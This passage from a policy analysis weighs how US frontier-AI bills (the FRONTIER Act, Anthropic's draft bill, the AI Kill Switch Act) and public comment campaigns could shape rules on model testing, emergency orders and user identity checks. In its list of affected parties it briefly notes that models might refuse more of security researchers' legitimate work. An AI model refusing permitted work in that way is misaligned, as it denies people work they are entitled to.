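Emergency orders would not be open to public comment. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, starting with a provisional order of up to 45 days. Only the developer could ask for a hearing, and until a final order replaced the provisional one, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. The secretary would have to publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. The Fable 5 order lasted 18 days, so a similar order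 could end before outsiders had any right to see the reasons for it. The Act would also limit the government by making these orders the only lawful way to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so the department could no longer use an is-informed letter for that purpose.

The bill will probably change before any vote. Broadband Breakfast reports in *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) that on 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would let stronger state laws stand and let officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards. Lau, Frame and colleagues add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Obernolte had not endorsed the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse when a new Congress convenes, with Democratic majorities in both houses. In *Priorities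 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects those majorities to press for safety rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while a Republican is president.

In October Politico published a different plan, a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would need no licence, so there would be no licensing rules to comment on either. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic admitted that a passage overriding some state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

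A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor wants it passed before the current Congress ends.

| Route | Status in early December 2026 | How officials could stop a model | Where the public could comment |
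|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | They couldn't, because the review is voluntary | Nowhere, unless an agency chose to ask |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee, with a rewrite under way | Emergency order | On three sets of rules, but not on an order |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulated in Congress; company promised revisions | By persuading a court | Nowhere in a court case, though a judge might accept a brief |
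| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Order to slow or shut down a system after an incident | Probably on the department's rules, due in 90 days |
| Existing export-control law | In force | Is-informed letter or regulation | Only if the Commerce Department chose to ask |

### What the FRONTIER Act leaves to rulemaking

Comments can change a rule only on questions that Congress leaves open. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the Under Secretary's power to make rules as "narrow", and the bill's text supports that description.

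| Question | Who decides under the bill as introduced |
|---|---|
| Which companies and models does the Act cover? | Congress. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but never lower them |
| What counts as a catastrophic risk? | Congress: broadly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
| Which subjects must a company's safety framework cover? | Congress, in a list that includes risk thresholds, outside assessment and the security of model weights |
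| How demanding must the framework be? | The Under Secretary, by rule |
| Who may verify a company's safety work, and by what methods? | The Under Secretary, by rule, though Congress requires independence from the industry |
| Which changes to a model require a new public report? | The Under Secretary, by rule, within a definition set by Congress |
| May the company release the model? | The company, unless the secretary issues an emergency order |

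A campaign demanding government approval for every release would therefore fail on these dockets. The Under Secretary would have no power to impose that requirement and could set the letters aside, as NIH did in 2009.

Even the second row from the bottom of that table, on how the rule would define "substantial modification", would matter a good deal to open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The bill gives releasing a model's weights as an example of such a modification, which requires a new report.

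The bill also leaves a large question of values unsettled. The verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No test can show how much drug discovery would have to speed up to justify a given chance of helping someone build a weapon, so Mendelson's argument for heeding large numbers of comments applies most naturally here. If the Under Secretary proposed a method for weighing benefits against risks, public views on it would be relevant in a way that letters about a computing threshold would not.

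#### Six months to write three sets of rules

The FAA took a year to turn its drone proposal into a final rule. The Under Secretary would have about half that time to issue three rules, and would have to set up an office first. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the bill establishes the post in a single line of its definitions section. If hiring staff and drafting the proposals took 60 days and the comment period lasted another 60, 60 days would remain to read and answer the comments and get through OIRA's review.

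Much of the technical groundwork is also missing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed another proposal for a federal framework and found that the proposal's main requirements relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist and would probably take several years to develop. The FRONTIER Act also depends on outside assessors, so it would face much the same difficulty.

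The shortage of time could help or hurt commenters. An office with few experts would especially need outside test results, but it would probably get most of them from the developers, in meetings held before it published anything. It might also decide that the deadline made prior comment impracticable and issue interim final rules. The bill requires the usual procedure, which includes the good cause exemption. Courts may not accept a six-month deadline as good cause, but by the time they ruled, developers would have built their compliance around the interim version.

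### Who would be affected?

The bill would require every company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a report when it releases a new one. Only developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and taken in more than $50 million would need a safety framework. Only those with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would need independent verification. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a sponsor as saying the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". The bill would also directly affect the organisations that want to verify them, since they would need licences.

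Many more people would feel the effects without having any duty under the Act:

- Business customers might wait longer for new models, or lose one they had built a product on.
- Security researchers might find that a model refused more of their legitimate work.
- Developers who adapt open-weight models could be caught by an emergency order against the original, which would also cover modified versions unless it said otherwise. It would bind only the original developer, related companies and people who knowingly acted with them, but a small firm might not want to find out in court which side of that line it was on.
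- Ordinary users would have a stake on both sides, because the people who might lose a useful product are also the people a safety rule protects.

People whom a rule affects only indirectly will probably campaign more readily against one that takes a model away than for one that makes a model safer, because the future victims of a catastrophe cannot organise.

### Minimum safety requirements for the largest developers

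Suppose the FRONTIER Act passes as introduced, and the Under Secretary proposes a rule requiring every safety framework to include at least 30 days of access for outside testers before a new model is released. Eight companies would have to comply. The predictions for this rule and the next one are inferences from the earlier cases.

The developers would comment at length, since a month's delay to each new model could cost them far more than commissioning any expert study. Universities, safety groups and would-be verifiers would comment too. A safety group might organise 300,000 form letters asking for a delay of 90 days instead of 30.

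If agencies respond to reasons, two comments would matter more than all of those letters. In one, a developer points out that a fix for a newly discovered weakness would also have to wait 30 days, while the flawed version stayed online. In the other, a laboratory reports that its last full test of whether a model could help with biological weapons took 45 days. The Under Secretary would probably exempt urgent fixes and might allow more time for biological weapons tests, but would give all the form letters a single answer.

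The bill requires a framework to include information on how the company sets risk thresholds and uses outside assessors. Developers could also argue that, legally, this lets the Under Secretary demand a fuller description but not dictate how long testing lasts. The Under Secretary would reply that the bill calls for "minimum requirements" and obliges companies to follow their own frameworks. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide without deferring to the department. Trahan's proposed power to order corrections might strengthen the department's position, depending on its wording.

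If political pressure decides the rule, the result depends on who runs the department. The bill has the commerce secretary appoint the Under Secretary and does not mention Senate confirmation, so senators may not get a hearing where they could extract promises. A Democratic Congress could still hold oversight hearings and control the budget. If the Under Secretary already supported the 30 days, 300,000 letters could help him or her defend that number against the White House, but they would be unlikely to raise it to 90 days if the president's officials disliked the rule.

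On the third view, the eight companies would settle most of the rule before the docket opened. Most later changes would weaken it, as with EPA's rules on toxic air pollution. The final version would look much like the proposal, with a few more exemptions.

Based on all three views, the final rule will most likely keep outside testing but relax its minor requirements. The length of the testing period is harder to predict because it depends on evidence that testers have yet to gather.

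### Limits on who may use a released model

Suppose the government proposes requiring developers to check the identity and nationality of anyone who wants to use a frontier model's full cybersecurity abilities, and to turn away citizens of listed countries unless they have a licence.

A rule on releasing frontier AI models would not fit any of the FRONTIER Act's three rulemakings. An emergency order could restrict use by "particular persons or categories of persons", and the Commerce Department could impose a similar limit under its export-control powers. Neither requires public comment. The public could comment only if the department chose to open a docket, as it did for hacking software in 2015, and it would be least likely to do so when it believed the danger was immediate.

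If the department did ask for comments, it could receive an enormous number. A company with 100 million American users could put a notice in its app, and if one user in 200 acted on it, the department would receive 500,000 comments. Universities, privacy groups, security firms and employers of foreign engineers would write separately. Open-weight developers would report that they cannot check who uses a model after people have downloaded it, so for them the rule could amount to a ban on publishing weights.

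The quality of those 500,000 comments would determine how much they counted as reasons. Ready-made messages would count for little, as Facebook's did in India, even if AI made each one look personal. A hospital's account of how its foreign security staff use the model during an attack would count for far more. The department has twice backed down on comparable questions when universities and security researchers explained how a control would affect their work.

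A campaign against this rule would also have a better chance politically. Users would blame the government more readily for a passport check than for a model that arrives a month late. They could complain to their representatives, and the companies would pay lobbyists to make the same case. But officials could present the rule as a way to keep hacking tools from citizens of hostile countries, and few politicians want to oppose that.

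Whether the rule regulates developers or users is a small drafting choice, but it affects the third view's prediction. A rule requiring developers to check identities would apply to eight companies, while one requiring each foreign user to apply for a licence would apply to thousands of people and employers, too many for officials to meet in private. In both versions, though, the firms and the users want the same thing, as they did in the drone and cryptocurrency cases.

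| | Minimum safety requirements | Limits on users |
|---|---|---|
| Likely commenters | Developers, verifiers, safety groups and their supporters | Users, employers, universities, security and privacy groups, developers |
| If reasons decide | Exemption for urgent fixes; longer testing only where someone proves the need | Exemptions for defenders and employees; open-weight problem forces a rewrite |
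| If political pressure decides | Letters protect the proposal if officials already want it | Officials retreat if users' anger reaches Congress, unless security fears prevail |
| If the number of affected parties decides | Developers settle it early, and later changes mostly loosen it | Large changes, because firms and many users are on the same side |
| Most likely outcome | Changed slightly | Changed substantially if there is a docket; no role for comments if there is an order |

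The department seems more likely to narrow the limits on users than to withdraw them completely. It could keep the check for the most dangerous abilities and drop it for everything else. Agencies have usually preferred to narrow a rule in this way rather than give it up.

### How much room would the public have?

A comment campaign might fail because a few companies hold most of the evidence and much of what they give the government would stay secret. The same facts made the Fable 5 dispute a negotiation. Under the FRONTIER Act, the public could not use the freedom of information law to get the verifiers' reports from the department. The companies would have to publish copies, but could black out trade secrets and anything that might endanger security. A commenter who wanted to show that 30 days of testing was too short would have to do it without seeing the most relevant results. In an emergency,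 there would be no time to comment.

People can still describe how a rule affects them without seeing classified tests, much as drone owners described their own flying. Secrecy also matters less for a limit on users than for the safety requirements, because it hides how dangerous a model is but not which hospital or laboratory would lose access.

The optimistic case is that many people use these models and many worry about them. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new group on AI safety. Any of these members might take up the cause of a comment campaign.

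That poll makes a large campaign plausible, but it is weak evidence of what commenters would ask for. Many of those voters were probably thinking of electricity bills and construction near their homes, since they also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. People who fear AI and people who depend on it would send opposing comments on the same rule. Writers and musicians could unite behind one demand in a British campaign on copyright, but no comparable group exists for the release of AI models.

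The pessimists have the stronger case on safety requirements and emergency orders. The optimists are probably right that a proposal could draw a record number of comments, particularly if it took away a popular product. But campaigns on net neutrality drew millions of comments without settling the policy, so officials would learn less from a record number than the optimists hope.

### Why strengthening a rule is harder than blocking it

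The 300,000 supporters of a 90-day test would have to get it through every stage, while the 500,000 opponents of identity checks could win by finding one serious flaw in the rule or by delaying it until a new government or Congress lost interest.

Blocking a rule may be easier than winning a stricter one, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a stricter rule needs legal authority (80 per cent likely), good evidence (50 per cent), officials who want it (40 per cent) and a win in court (70 per cent). If these chances are independent, the campaign for it succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. If opponents of a rule have four independent ways to stop it, each with a 15 per cent chance of working, at least one works about 48 per cent of the time.

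The law also favours weaker rules over stricter ones. A final rule must follow reasonably from the proposal, so if the Under Secretary proposed 30 days and then required a government licence, developers could complain that they had no chance to comment on it. An agency can more safely drop part of what it proposed. A developer can sue over a strict rule because it costs money, while a citizen who thinks a rule is too weak must show a court a concrete injury, which is difficult when the harm is a possible catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act's one-way thresholds add to this bias, because no number of comments could bring a smaller company under the Act.

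If opponents used comments to defeat the rule on minimum requirements, they would gain time and avoid the detail the rule would have added. But the largest developers would still have to publish a safety framework covering the subjects listed in the Act, and the Under Secretary would still have a legal duty to issue a rule.

Rules sometimes get stricter after a comment campaign, as they did for organic food and, in 2015, for net neutrality, but in both cases part of the industry wanted the stricter version. Parts of the AI industry might also support stricter rules on frontier models. Verification organisations would gain work from more testing, and developers that already test thoroughly might want their rivals to have to do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the AI laws in New York and Illinois, and a journalist quoted in Broadband Breakfast's preview of the new Congress expects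 less industry resistance to a federal law modelled on those laws. Such companies have reason to support a rule that requires what they already do, but much less reason to support one that requires more.

So far, people who want stronger rules have had more success with the bill than they could expect from filing comments in a docket. Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft on 4 June and took criticism for seven weeks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the July version shortened the deadline for reporting a safety incident from 15 days to 72 hours. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Trahan called critics' feedback "a big reason" for the bill's strength.

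Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the July bill but asked for powers to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe was imminent. Trahan's November outline includes a similar power. Fathom may have persuaded her, or the election that gave her party both houses of Congress may have let her ask for what she already wanted.

Opponents used the same opening in June, when 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The July bill narrowed the freeze to three subjects, and Trahan's November outline would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. If that change survives, a group that failed to get 90 days of testing from the Under Secretary could ask a state legislature for it instead.
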